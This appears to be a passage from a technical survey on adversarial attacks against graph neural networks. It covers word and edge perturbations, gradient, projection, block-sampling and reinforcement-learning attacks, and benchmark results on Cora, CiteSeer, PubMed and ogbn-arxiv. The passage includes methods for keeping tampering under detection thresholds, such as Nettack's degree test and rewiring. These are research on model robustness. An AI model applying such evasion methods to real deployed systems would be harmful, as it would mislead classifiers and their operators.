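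Another difference is that the theorem removes ReLU. As a result, the relaxed optimum is not in general an upper bound on what an attack on the real network can achieve, although Mafi and colleagues state that it is. A counterexample is a single node with one possible word, a first layer that computes two hidden values with weights 1 and −1, and a second layer that adds them. Merging the layers gives the weight 1 − 1 = 0, so the word never changes the linear model's output. The network with ReLU outputs 0 without the word and 1 with it. The theorem is correct for linear GCNs, but for ordinary ones it is a good heuristic without a guarantee.

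The third simplification is the continuous budget. A Frobenius budget of 10 spread over Cora's 2,708 papers changes each paper by roughly 0.2, divided among many words. An author can't add a fiftieth of a word to an abstract, so the whole-graph results on Cora and CiteSeer show a mathematical weakness more than a usable attack. The single-target experiments, which add or remove whole words, are closer to what an author could do.

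The damage also depends heavily on the experimental set-up. With the standard split of Kipf and Welling, which has few labelled papers, SepAttack reduced an undefended GCN on Cora to 16.0% accuracy. In the ablation, which used a different split, the same budget on the same graph left 65.4%. The 16.0% was the baseline for an experiment in which Mafi and colleagues used their solution to train more robust models, penalising any change in output when the features shift along $\pm\Delta X^\star$. This training raised accuracy under attack to 41.3% and lowered clean accuracy by only half a point. On PubMed it raised accuracy under attack by just two points, from 40.6% to 42.6%. They did not test it against attacks that avoid the protected direction.

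### Well-connected nodes as senders and as targets

Under the theorem, the nodes with the most links receive the largest edits, yet Ngo and colleagues and Zügner and colleagues found that such nodes are the hardest to flip. An edit at a well-connected node spreads to many others, which helps an attacker who wants to disturb the whole graph. But the node's own score is an average over many neighbours, so each edit in its surroundings changes that score only slightly. In the regular graph from earlier, the target's own words have a weight of 1/(d + 1) in its score, where d is the degree.

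The single-target version of SepAttack drops $\sqrt{d_u+1}$ and uses the target's column of $\hat{A}^L$. With a single target, the most influential nodes are often neighbours with few links, as Finkelshtein and colleagues observed.

### A few accessible nodes and no view of the model

Real attackers rarely control the best-connected accounts in a social network. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) therefore studies an attacker who can change the features of only a small number of nodes, excluding prominent ones such as celebrities. The attacker aims to lower a trained model's overall accuracy and sees the input data, but not the model's predictions or the internal vectors it computes for each node, which earlier attacks of this type required.

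*Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) also assumes that the attacker cannot probe the model. It treats the choice of nodes as influence maximisation, the task of finding a small set of nodes whose effect spreads furthest through a network. *GAIM* (2024) also looks for the most influential nodes, and chooses them together with the feature changes. It reports a significant impact from editing a few low-degree nodes. Variants of the attack target particular labels.

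These rules exclude the nodes that would receive most of the budget under the separation theorem. Mafi and colleagues suggest keeping the theorem's proportions among the nodes that remain accessible. With 100 randomly chosen nodes, this did better than spreading the changes evenly, although they have no proof that it is the best choice.

An attacker who cannot see the model needs to know which words to change as well as which nodes. In the ablation, the best allocation left accuracy unchanged when combined with a random feature pattern. The attacker might learn which words matter from a surrogate or from knowledge of the subject. PubMed is a partial exception, because at the largest budget, changing every feature of every paper by the same amount did slightly more damage than SepAttack. This requires no knowledge of the model, but it would add a small amount of every word in the vocabulary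 to every abstract, which is the kind of change that Finkelshtein and colleagues introduced their second cap to prevent.

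## Choosing which edges to add or delete

An attacker who changes edges edits only the matrix A. Edge changes usually have a larger effect than the same number of word changes, but the best ones are harder to find. In the linearised GCN, word flips have independent effects. Flipping an edge (adding a missing one or deleting an existing one) also changes the weights of all the other edges at its two ends, so the value of one flip depends on the others.

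### Edge flips in the toy graph

In the toy graph, the attacker can delete the edge from the target to n1, add an edge from the target to the distant node d, or do both.

| Change | Nodes averaged | Sum of their scores | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 2 | +0.5 |
| delete the edge to n1 | 3 | 1 | +0.33 |
| add an edge to d | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 4 | −1 | −0.25 |

Two edge flips achieve what took three word flips, and adding the edge to d lowers the margin more than deleting the edge to n1. A deletion only removes one neighbour's support, here a score of +1. An addition can connect the target to any node in the graph, so the attacker can pick one that strongly favours the wrong class. The attacker can also run out of useful edges to delete. After the edges to both n1 and n2 are gone, the target's own +1 still balances n3's −1, so deletions alone cannot lower the margin below 0.

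Averaging widens the difference between adding d and deleting n1. Suppose d had a score of −1, as far from zero as n1's. Adding d would leave a sum of 1 over five nodes, a margin of 0.2, while deleting n1 would leave the same sum over three nodes, a margin of 0.33.

Wu and colleagues saw the same preference in attacks on Cora-ML, which added edges more often than they deleted them and tended to link the target to papers with different words and labels. They measured the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two papers share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. In one example, Nettack deleted the target's edge to a paper with a similarity of 0.113 and added edges to two papers that shared no words with the target.

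This suggests a rule that needs only class labels: delete edges within a class and add edges between classes. Researchers use a random version of this rule, called DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), as a baseline. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) let attackers add or delete edges in Cora, up to 5% of the original number. DICE raised a fixed GCN's error rate only from 18.2% to 18.9%, while their own method raised it to 28.0%. The choice of which nodes from different classes to connect evidently matters a great deal.

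### The number of possible flips

A graph with N nodes has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the attacker can flip each of them. In ogbn-arxiv that makes 14.3 billion, almost 4,000 times as many as in Cora. Storing a graph is cheap, because the computer only needs to list the edges that exist. An attacker who wants to know what a missing edge would do, however, has to compute something for that missing edge, and nearly all pairs are missing edges. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, compared the memory needed for the full matrix A with the memory needed for a list of edges:

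| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | List of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,300 | 114.71 GB | 23.32 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 23.99 TB | 2.47 GB |
| Papers100M | 111.1 million | 49.34 PB | 32.31 GB |

An attack that uses the full matrix also needs several times the matrix's own memory for intermediate results, about 20 GB on PubMed. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid examining every pair of nodes and in what they examine instead.

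### Nettack's edge score

Nettack needs the graph, the features and some labels, from which it trains its linear surrogate. While it changes edges, the product C = XW stays constant, so the rival class's lead at the target v is

$$\sum_u [\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\,\left(C_{uc} - C_{uc_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

An edge flip affects this sum only through row v of $\hat{A}^2$. Recomputing the row from scratch for each candidate would take too long, but each of its entries has a simple form. Write $\tilde{a}_{vk}$ for the entries of A + I and $\tilde{d}_k$ for the degree of node k plus one. Then

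$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v \tilde{d}_u}} \sum_k \frac{\tilde{a}_{vk}\,\tilde{a}_{ku}}{\tilde{d}_k}$$

The sum runs over the possible middle nodes k of a two-step walk from v to u. Flipping the edge between nodes m and n changes only $\tilde{a}_{mn}$, $\tilde{d}_m$ and $\tilde{d}_n$, so only the terms for k = m and k = n can change. Nettack subtracts the two old terms, adds the two new ones and updates the factor in front of the sum. This takes a small number of operations that doesn't depend on the size of the graph.

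The rest is a greedy search:

1. List the flips that touch an attacker node and pass the degree test described below.
2. Compute the rival's exact lead in the surrogate after each of them.
3. Make the flip with the largest lead, or the best word flip if that scores higher.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

In a direct attack on Cora, step 1 lists at most 2,707 flips, one for each of the other papers. An influencer attack through five neighbours has about 13,500 possible flips. For each flip, Nettack updates the entries for the nodes within two hops of the target. The amount of computation therefore grows in proportion to the budget, the number of attacker nodes, the size of the graph and the size of the two-hop neighbourhood.

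The exact score also counts the new neighbour's own neighbours. Suppose the target has three links and the attacker adds a fourth, either to a paper with one other link or to a hub with 99 others. The papers behind them all have three links each. The first paper's words reach the target with weight 0.138, and those of the paper behind it with weight 0.075. The hub's own words have a weight of only 0.009, but those of its 99 neighbours have a combined weight of 0.22, so linking the target to a hub mostly brings in the words of the hub's neighbours.

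The greedy search can miss the best combination of flips. For example, in a modified toy graph, n1 and n2 score +1.2 each, the target scores +0.9, and n3 and several distant nodes score −1. With a budget of two flips, the greedy attacker first adds an edge to a distant node, because that lowers the margin to 0.26, while the best deletion would lower it only to 0.37. The best second flip is to delete the edge to n1, which leaves a margin of +0.025. Deleting the edges to both n1 and n2 would have given −0.05 and flipped the prediction. As with words, the scores are exact only for the surrogate.

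### Nettack's degree test

Many real networks have a few nodes with a great many links and many nodes with few. A power law, in which the share of nodes with degree x is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, often describes this roughly. Zügner and colleagues allow an edge flip only if the degrees before and after the attack could plausibly come from the same power law. Let n be the number of nodes with at least some minimum degree $d_{\min}$, and let $d_i$ be their degrees. They estimate the exponent as

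$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_i \log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \frac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

and compute the log-likelihood of the degrees, which measures how well the power law fits them:

$$\ell = n\log\alpha + n\,\alpha\log d_{\min} - (\alpha + 1)\sum_i \log d_i$$

The 2018 conference paper has a plus sign before the last term. Zügner and colleagues corrected it to a minus in an erratum, which makes sense because large degrees are improbable under a power law. They also corrected the code in December 2021, so earlier experiments with that code presumably used a somewhat different test. The erratum has α − 1 in the bracket, but α + 1 fits the first two terms.

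The test compares two explanations. Either one power law produced both lists of degrees, or each list has its own:

$$\Lambda = 2\,\ell(\text{original}) + 2\,\ell(\text{altered}) - 2\,\ell(\text{both lists together})$$

If the two lists are identical, Λ is 0. If they are large independent samples from the same power law, Λ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Nettack accepts a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004, which corresponds to a critical p-value of 0.95.

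Statisticians usually set this value at 0.05 to keep false alarms rare. Zügner and colleagues argue that someone looking for tampering would accept many false alarms to avoid missing it. At 0.95, two independent samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time. An altered graph can still pass because, unlike an independent sample, it shares almost all its degrees with the original, so Λ starts at 0 and each flip changes it only slightly.

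The check takes as little computation as the edge score, because adding or deleting an edge changes only two degrees, so Nettack only has to update n and the sum of the logarithms. Zügner and colleagues found that Λ kept growing when they turned the check off, and that the attack still worked when they left it on.

### Ranking flips by gradient

If the model is differentiable, the attacker can treat the entries of the adjacency matrix A as continuous variables and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each one, which is how fast the loss would change if that entry changed slightly. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is, so the attacker wants to increase it. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every pair of nodes.

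GradArgmax, the version by Dai and colleagues, gives every pair of nodes a coefficient, 1 if they share an edge and 0 if they don't, and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to each coefficient. The attacker adds missing edges with large positive gradients and deletes existing edges with large negative ones, starting with the largest in magnitude. The attacker needs white-box access or a surrogate model to compute these gradients, and because the method covers all pairs, the computation grows with the square of the number of nodes.

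The Fast Gradient Attack (FGA) in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recomputes the gradient after every flip. It trains a GCN, computes the gradient of the target's loss for every node pair and averages the two entries for each undirected edge. It then flips the pair with the largest absolute value, skipping pairs where this would add an existing edge or delete a missing one, and repeats until it has made K flips. GradArgmax computes gradients only once, according to *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020). It therefore needs less computation, but it cannot account for how the first flip changes the value of the second.

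FGA has three versions. The direct attack flips only edges connected to the target node, the indirect attack flips only edges not connected to it, and the unlimited attack can flip any edge. The indirect attack is more restricted than an influencer attack, which can still change the target's own edges.

### Why a gradient misjudges a whole flip

A gradient can misjudge a whole edge just as it can misjudge a whole word, and the toy graph shows by how much. Give the new edge to d a weight w between 0 and 1. The margin is then

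$$\frac{2 - 2w}{4 + w}, \qquad \text{with slope } \frac{-10}{(4+w)^2}$$

At w = 0 the slope is −0.625, so the gradient predicts that adding a full edge will take the margin from 0.5 to −0.125 and flip the predicted class. The margin actually ends at 0. The gradient also predicts that deleting the edge to n1 will leave a margin of 0.375, but the true value is 0.333. In this model the gradient always overestimates the effect of additions and underestimates the effect of deletions, because each unit of edge weight matters less as the total weight in the average grows. The error is 25% for a target with three links and 1% for a target with 99.

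In a real GCN, ReLU also adds errors. Zügner and colleagues plotted the gradient against the actual change in loss for individual entries of A, and found that the gradient sometimes even had the wrong sign. They say this is why Nettack, which computes the actual change, beat a gradient attack in their tests.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, reduce the error by averaging the gradient at several weights between 0 and 1. In the toy graph, averaging the slopes at w = 0.5 and w = 1 gives −0.45, which is closer than −0.625 to the true change of −0.5. They vary one edge at a time and hold the rest of the graph fixed, whereas the integrated gradients of Wu and colleagues vary all entries together. Doing this for every pair would take too much computation, so Liu and colleagues first make a shortlist with the ordinary gradient. This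 shortlist omits edges that the ordinary gradient badly underestimates.

They also found that gradients vary with the surrogate's random starting weights, an error that averaging over edge weights does not remove. When they retrained a surrogate 500 times from different starting weights, the gradients of two edges averaged 0.007 and 0.004. Flipping the first edge was indeed more effective, but in a single training run the order of the gradients could reverse. Because each round of the attack trains a new surrogate, they reduce this error by carrying over part of the gradient from earlier rounds. They developed these methods for poisoning, where the attacker has to retrain anyway, but an evasion attacker who relies on one surrogate faces the same uncertainty.

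### Relaxing edges to probabilities

Xu and colleagues avoid choosing flips one by one. They give each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs a variable $s_i$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of flipping that pair, and they adjust all the variables together. The attack requires the model's weights, the features and the labels, and has three steps:

1. Move all the variables a small step in the direction that makes the model's predictions worse.
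2. Project the result back onto the budget. If the variables add up to more than the budget Δ, subtract the same number μ from each one and cut off the values below 0 and above 1, with μ chosen so that the rest add up to exactly Δ.
3. After many rounds, draw whole flips at random according to the final probabilities. Repeat the draw several times, discard draws that exceed the budget, and keep the one that does the most damage.

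Suppose the budget is one flip and three pairs have reached 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The projection subtracts μ = 0.2 and sets negative results to 0, which gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A later gradient step can raise the third value again. A random draw using these values as probabilities flips both of the first two pairs 21% of the time, and the attacker discards those draws because they exceed the budget. Xu and colleagues ran 200 rounds and drew 20 samples.

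This is PGD applied to edges instead of features. Because it updates all the variables together, it can reverse an early choice, which a greedy search can't. In the comparison on Cora with a budget of 5% of edges, PGD reached an error rate of 28.0%, against 25.2% for a greedy gradient attack on the same fixed model.

PGD's weak point is its last step, rounding the fractional solution to whole edges. The best fractional solution may spread small probabilities over many edges, and a graph with fractional edges can fool a model that no nearby graph with whole edges fools. Geisler and colleagues recommend checking how much is lost in rounding. PGD also stores a number for every pair of nodes, so it needs too much memory to run on ogbn-arxiv with ordinary hardware.

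### A subgraph around one target

An attacker with a single target can ignore most of the graph. The Simplified Gradient-based Attack (SGA) of Li and colleagues uses a linearised GCN as its surrogate and extracts the subgraph within two hops of the target. This subgraph only allows the attacker to delete edges or link nearby nodes, so SGA also adds some distant nodes. It finds the surrogate's second most probable class for the target and, from the nodes of that class, keeps the Δ nodes whose potential edges to the target have the largest gradients. It then flips one edge at a time within this small graph. Whenever it links the target to a new node, it adds that node's neighbourhood to the subgraph.

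On PubMed, SGA was up to 1,976 times as fast as Nettack for direct attacks and up to 5,753 times as fast for influencer attacks. The speedup is smaller on densely linked graphs because the two-hop neighbourhood grows roughly with the square of the average degree, which is about 4 in Cora but 100 in the Reddit graph that Li and colleagues also used. Geisler and colleagues found that on Products, SGA with a four-step surrogate typically needed more than 32 GB of memory.

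Li and colleagues also had to correct a numerical problem. Their surrogate was often so confident that its probabilities rounded to 1 and 0, and the gradients vanished. To prevent this, they divide the class scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax. Mathematically, the softmax cancels and their loss is the difference between two raw scores, so the problem comes from the order of computation and not from the attack itself.

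SGA considers new neighbours from only one class. Geisler and colleagues suspect that such restrictions explain why SGA flipped fewer targets than their own attack in most comparisons with fixed weights.

### Random blocks for large graphs

Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), by Geisler and colleagues, uses the same probabilities as Xu and colleagues but stores them only for a small, randomly selected block of b node pairs at any time. It treats all other pairs as having probability 0. Like PGD, the attack needs the model, the graph and the labels.

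1. Draw b pairs at random and set their probabilities to 0.
2. Compute the gradient for these pairs only, take a step, and project onto the budget as PGD does.
3. Keep the pairs whose probabilities are still above 0 and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half are above 0, drop the lowest, so that half of the block is always free for new pairs.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the probabilities of those that remain.
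5. Draw whole flips from the probabilities, within the budget.

*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) builds on this attack and compares its third step to survival of the fittest. The attack's extra memory depends on the block size, not the number of nodes. On ogbn-arxiv, training a model and attacking all nodes with 500 rounds of PR-BCD took less than two minutes in total.

Surprisingly, such a small sample is enough. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used blocks of a million pairs on the same graph, with 200 rounds of replacement. Even if every round had brought in a million new pairs, the attack would have covered only 1.4% of the 14.3 billion. A small sample probably works because many flips are nearly interchangeable. In the toy graph, any node like d would do, and a large graph contains thousands of nodes from each wrong class. Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD matched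 full PGD on small graphs over a wide range of block sizes. On larger graphs the block size mattered more, though extra rounds could make up for a small block.

A greedy variant, GR-BCD, flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block and needs even less memory, because the block can be smaller than the budget.

PR-BCD is not guaranteed to find an attack close to the worst possible one. If a model keeps 60% accuracy against it, a better attack might push that lower, so 60% is only an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy. PR-BCD also needs useful gradients, so it could choose edges poorly if the victim model has non-differentiable steps.

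Even with a small block, the attacker has to run the victim model, and Papers100M, with its 111 million nodes, is too large for an ordinary GCN to process at once. Geisler and colleagues therefore attacked PPRGo on this graph. PPRGo is a GNN that replaces repeated averaging with a single weighted average over the nodes most relevant to the target, using weights like those a search engine uses to rank pages. They derived a formula for how these weights change when the attacker edits the edges coming into one node. With this formula, one round took under ten seconds and 11 GB of memory was enough, while they estimate that earlier methods would need about an exabyte. This version attacks only one target at a time.

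### Spending a shared budget on the right nodes

When the attacker wants to lower a model's accuracy on the whole graph, the loss they maximise implicitly determines which nodes the attack targets. Most earlier attacks maximise the cross-entropy used in training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, averaged over nodes. Geisler and colleagues often saw this loss rise on large graphs while the accuracy stayed the same.

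The reason is the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's raw score, which determines how strongly the attack favors each node when using its budget. The table gives this slope for a problem with two classes. Geisler and colleagues use the tanh margin as the replacement loss in PGD and PR-BCD. It applies tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, to the strongest wrong class's lead over the correct class.

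| Probability of the correct class | Slope of the cross-entropy | Slope of the tanh margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (already misclassified) | 0.95 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 (on the boundary) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 (confidently correct) | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

With cross-entropy loss, the attack makes most of its edge changes around nodes that the model already misclassifies, which doesn't lower accuracy further. The tanh margin loss concentrates the changes around nodes near the decision boundary, where flipping a single edge can change the predicted label.

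Leaving misclassified nodes out of the cross-entropy worked well for greedy attacks but hardly helped PGD. Geisler and colleagues suggest that a node stops contributing to the loss as soon as it is misclassified, after which the projection lowers the probabilities of the flips that fooled the model, and the node moves back across the decision boundary. The tanh margin avoids this because it still rewards pushing a node slightly past the boundary. A weak attack on a large graph may therefore be due more to a badly chosen loss than to a robust model.

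### Learning from predicted labels alone

All the methods so far need gradients or a surrogate. Dai and colleagues also consider an attacker who can submit altered graphs to the victim model and see only the predicted labels. Their method, RL-S2V, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. The agent flips one edge at a time, seeing the target and the current graph before each flip, until it has made m flips. Its only reward comes after the last flip and is +1 if the model misclassifies the target and −1 if it does not.

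The agent learns a function Q that estimates the final reward from each possible action. Scoring every pair of nodes would again be too expensive, so Dai and colleagues split the choice of an edge into two choices of a node:

$$Q_1(\text{graph}, u) = \max_w\; Q_2(\text{graph}, u, w)$$

The function $Q_1$ estimates the best outcome the agent can reach if node u is one end of the edge. The agent picks the u with the highest estimate, then uses $Q_2$ to pick the best partner w. On Cora, the agent scores about 5,400 nodes per flip instead of 3.7 million pairs. If both functions are accurate, choosing the ends one at a time still finds the best edge, because the best first node is one of that edge's ends.

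Small GNNs compute $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ from the features and links around each node. The agent trains on many targets with the same two functions, so it can later propose flips for unseen targets without querying the victim model about them. If the victim model also returns confidence scores, the attacker can use the loss as a more informative reward.

In the toy graph, a label gives the agent little information. With m = 2, an agent that deletes the edge to n1 and then makes a useless flip gets a reward of −1, the same as if both flips had been useless. The agent gets no sign that the deletion helps until it happens to add an edge to d in the same attempt. Learning from such sparse rewards usually takes many queries, which an operator might notice.

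For node classification, Dai and colleagues tested RL-S2V only on deleting a single edge within two hops of the target. This space was small enough to search exhaustively, and RL-S2V came close to the optimum. On CiteSeer, it reduced accuracy from 71.6% to 62.7%, compared with 62.5% for the exhaustive search. The result shows that the agent can learn from labels, but it does not test whether the agent can plan several flips, which is what reinforcement learning is for. Dai and colleagues did include added edges in their experiments on classifying whole graphs.

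### Limits on the allowed flips

The apparent strength of an edge attack depends as much on which flips the rules allow as on the search method. For an attack on all nodes, Geisler and colleagues set one shared budget, a fraction of the edges in the graph. For an attack on a single target, they set a budget proportional to the target's degree. The toy target has three links, so a budget of half its degree allows one flip, which is not enough for the attack to succeed, and a budget equal to its degree allows three. Zügner and colleagues would allow five, the degree plus two.

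Gosch and colleagues add per-node limits to a shared budget, which complicates the search because every undirected edge counts towards the limits of both its endpoints. A greedy attacker can skip any flip that would break a limit. PGD and PR-BCD can no longer subtract one number μ from all probabilities, because different nodes may exceed their limits by different amounts.

The distance limit of Dai and colleagues forbids new edges between nodes more than a few hops apart but does not restrict deletions. In the toy graph, it rules out the edge to d, the most useful flip. The attacker must then choose among nodes near the target, which tend to resemble it in a homophilous graph. The strongest flips join unlike nodes, so a distance limit may weaken an attack more than a modest cut in the budget would.

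Some attacks only delete edges. This can be realistic because users on many social networks can remove a friend freely but need the other person's consent to add one. The restriction can also come from the implementation. As Li and colleagues point out, GradArgmax can save memory by storing only the existing edges, but then it has no gradients for missing edges and can't add any. With a budget equal to the target's degree, a direct attack of this kind would remove all the target's links. Li and colleagues considered that an unfair comparison, so they used the version with the full matrix. In the toy graph, no set of deletions flips the prediction.

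Rewiring combines a deletion with an addition. In *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) define it as deleting the edge between a first and a second node, and linking the first node to a third node exactly two hops away from it. The number of edges and the first node's degree stay the same, while the second node's degree falls by one and the third's rises by one.

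Ma and colleagues argue that rewiring is also less visible in the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. These eigenvalues describe, among other things, how well connected the graph is. Let x be an eigenvector of length 1, with one value for each node. To a first approximation, adding an edge between nodes f and t raises the eigenvalue by $(x_f - x_t)^2$, and deleting an edge between f and s lowers it by $(x_f - x_s)^2$. Rewiring f from s to t therefore changes it by

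$$(x_f - x_t)^2 - (x_f - x_s)^2 = (2x_f - x_t - x_s)(x_s - x_t)$$

The two effects partly cancel. For the smallest eigenvalues, neighbouring nodes also have similar values in x, so both terms are small when t is only two hops from f. An edge to a distant node usually causes a larger change.

ReWatt, an attack by Ma and colleagues, also uses reinforcement learning and learns from labels alone. For each rewiring, it chooses an edge, which of its two nodes to keep, and a new node to connect to the kept one. It gets a reward of 1 when the label changes and a small penalty for every rewiring that does not change it, so it learns to use few rewirings. Ma and colleagues tested it on classifying whole graphs, not single nodes.

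For a single target, deleting the target's edge to n1 and adding one to d would be a rewiring if d were two hops away. The target would keep its three links. If n1 had exactly one more link than d, the two would swap degrees, and Nettack's Λ would stay at 0.

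## How much damage edge changes do

Two groups published the first attacks on GNNs in 2018. Zügner and colleagues made a GCN misclassify almost every target, while Dai and colleagues lowered its accuracy by about ten points. Most of the difference in damage comes from the rules each group set for the attacker.

### The first results, from 2018

In each run, Zügner and colleagues picked 40 targets from the papers their surrogate classified correctly. They took the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 chosen at random. The attacker could make two more changes than the target had links. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly after the attack.

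| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack through five neighbours | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| random edges to nodes of other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| gradient attack on the target | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Nettack on the target | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

These are poisoning results, because Zügner and colleagues trained a new GCN on each altered graph. Nettack could change words as well as edges. For a GCN with fixed weights, they plotted each target's margin but gave no success rate. They describe direct attacks as extremely successful, with almost every target misclassified even after retraining. They consider retraining the harder case for the attacker, so the fixed GCN presumably misclassified at least as many targets. Influencer attacks also worked on the fixed model but did less damage than direct attacks.

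On the political blogs graph, random edges did more harm than the gradient attack. That graph has only two classes, so every random edge to the other class pushes the prediction toward the same wrong answer. In Cora-ML, the random edges to other classes are spread over six wrong answers.

Much of Nettack's success comes from its budget, which allows as many changes as the target has links, plus two. An attacker can delete all the target's original links and still add two false ones. Having many links gives a node little protection, because the budget grows with them. After the attack, the GCN correctly classified 0.3% of the targets with one to five links and only 5% of those with more than 100.

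Dai and colleagues allowed a much smaller change, deleting one edge near the target, and kept the model's weights fixed. This lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 71.2%, so about one in eight of the papers it had classified correctly were misclassified after losing a single citation. On a graph of financial transactions, accuracy fell from 88.67% to 85.43%.

### A benchmark with tuned models and well-connected targets

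Ngo and colleagues argue that later studies are hard to compare because each chose its own targets, victim models and data splits. Their 2026 benchmark tests six published attacks and a simple baseline with the same procedure. The attacks are Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack, which is similar to Nettack but faster and considers only new neighbours with certain positions in the graph's local structure.

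Ngo and colleagues used 354,501 of their 453,461 training runs to choose settings for the models. For a GCN, they tried 2,187 combinations of depth, width, learning rate and other settings on each data split, and kept the one with the best accuracy on clean validation papers. Anyone deploying a model would do something similar, but many earlier studies attacked models with fixed settings. Tuning for accuracy changed the attacks' success rates by about five points on average, and generally made models more vulnerable on Cora and CiteSeer.

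Each run has 50 targets that the victim classifies correctly before the attack: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and ten chosen at random. With five splits and three runs per split, each success rate is based on 750 attacks. The attacks are grey-box and use a tuned surrogate. The budget is one to five edge changes regardless of how many links the target has, unlike in the 2018 experiments.

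The next table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN with fixed weights misclassified.

| Attack and graph | 1 change | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, Cora | 29.6 | 49.6 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| FGA, Cora | 27.9 | 46.1 | 55.7 | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| Baseline, Cora | 13.2 | 22.5 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 32.1 |
| Nettack, CiteSeer | 28.1 | 45.3 | 49.9 | 58.9 | 59.7 |
| Nettack, PubMed | 33.7 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 58.7 |
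| Baseline, PubMed | 10.9 | 15.5 | 17.2 | 18.8 | 23.6 |

Changing one edge causes the model to misclassify about three targets in ten, and changing a second adds roughly 20 percentage points. Each further change adds less, and the success rates level off near 60%. The papers that are still classified correctly probably include many of the best-connected ones and many that the model classified most confidently. These success rates are high for so few changes, but far below the 99% reported in 2018.

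The strongest attack depends on the victim model. PR-BCD was the strongest against a GCN on Cora and CiteSeer, where it flipped 53.9% and 54.7% of the targets with two changes. It was no longer the strongest against GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA, three GNN designs that combine neighbours' vectors in different ways. Its surrogate was a GCN, and its changes seem to fit that model too closely to transfer well. Nettack transferred better and did best in 36 of the 48 comparisons with two to five changes on the three citation graphs.

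GraphSAGE was the hardest of the four to attack. Nettack flipped 44.8% of its targets on GraphSAGE, 48.5% on GIN and 51.2% on the GCN, averaged over the three graphs and five budgets. This may be because GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from the mixture of its neighbours' vectors, so false neighbours cannot dilute it.

### Why well-connected targets resist

Ngo and colleagues also broke down the results by the target's degree. The percentages below are averages, with fixed weights, over the four undefended models and three strong attacks (Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD).

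| Links of the target | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, Cora | 88 | 79 | 61 | 50 | 31 | 6 |
| Misclassified, CiteSeer | 84 | 71 | 47 | 26 | 35 | 0 |

The decline is not perfectly smooth, since on Cora the rate rises back to 47% at 12 links. However, few papers have that many links, and the results there vary widely between runs. The benchmark also gives success rates of only 5% to 28% for the group of targets with the most links, which follows the same pattern, although those figures are for retrained models.

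As with word changes, most of this comes from averaging. If an attacker adds five false neighbours to a paper with three links, the model averages over nine nodes, including the paper itself, and five of them are false. If the paper has 50 links, five of 56 are false, or 9%. A false neighbour that strongly favours the wrong class can have more influence than its share of the average, but in a paper with 50 links it has many genuine neighbours to outweigh.

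Zügner and colleagues found that having many connections gave a node almost no protection, because their attack, Nettack, was allowed more changes for better-connected targets. Both results are correct for their budgets. Someone attacking a popular account with a handful of fake links faces the situation Ngo and colleagues describe, and would need Nettack's larger budget to expect Nettack's success.

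The average success rate therefore depends on which nodes are targeted. Using degree as one of the criteria for selecting targets lowered success rates by 9.8 points on average, and by as much as 27 points on PubMed. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations overstated how fragile GNNs are, because those evaluations rarely included hubs and mostly used small graphs with few links per node. Many real networks are more densely linked than Cora.

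### Results on ogbn-arxiv

Ngo and colleagues could evaluate only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline on ogbn-arxiv, although the graph is small by industrial standards. FGA and PGD ran out of memory on graphics cards with 44 GB, and the researchers stopped any experiment that ran longer than 120 hours. Nettack needed about 21 minutes to make one change at one target, including the time to train its surrogate, while SGA needed about four seconds. The percentages are again for fixed weights.

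| Victim and attack | 1 change | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, SGA | 36.7 | 48.7 | 56.0 | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| GCN, PR-BCD | 23.3 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 39.3 |
| GCN, baseline | 16.0 | 30.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 36.7 |
| GraphSAGE, SGA | 40.7 | 56.0 | 63.3 | 72.0 | 71.3 |
| GraphSAGE, PR-BCD | 20.7 | 24.7 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 28.0 |
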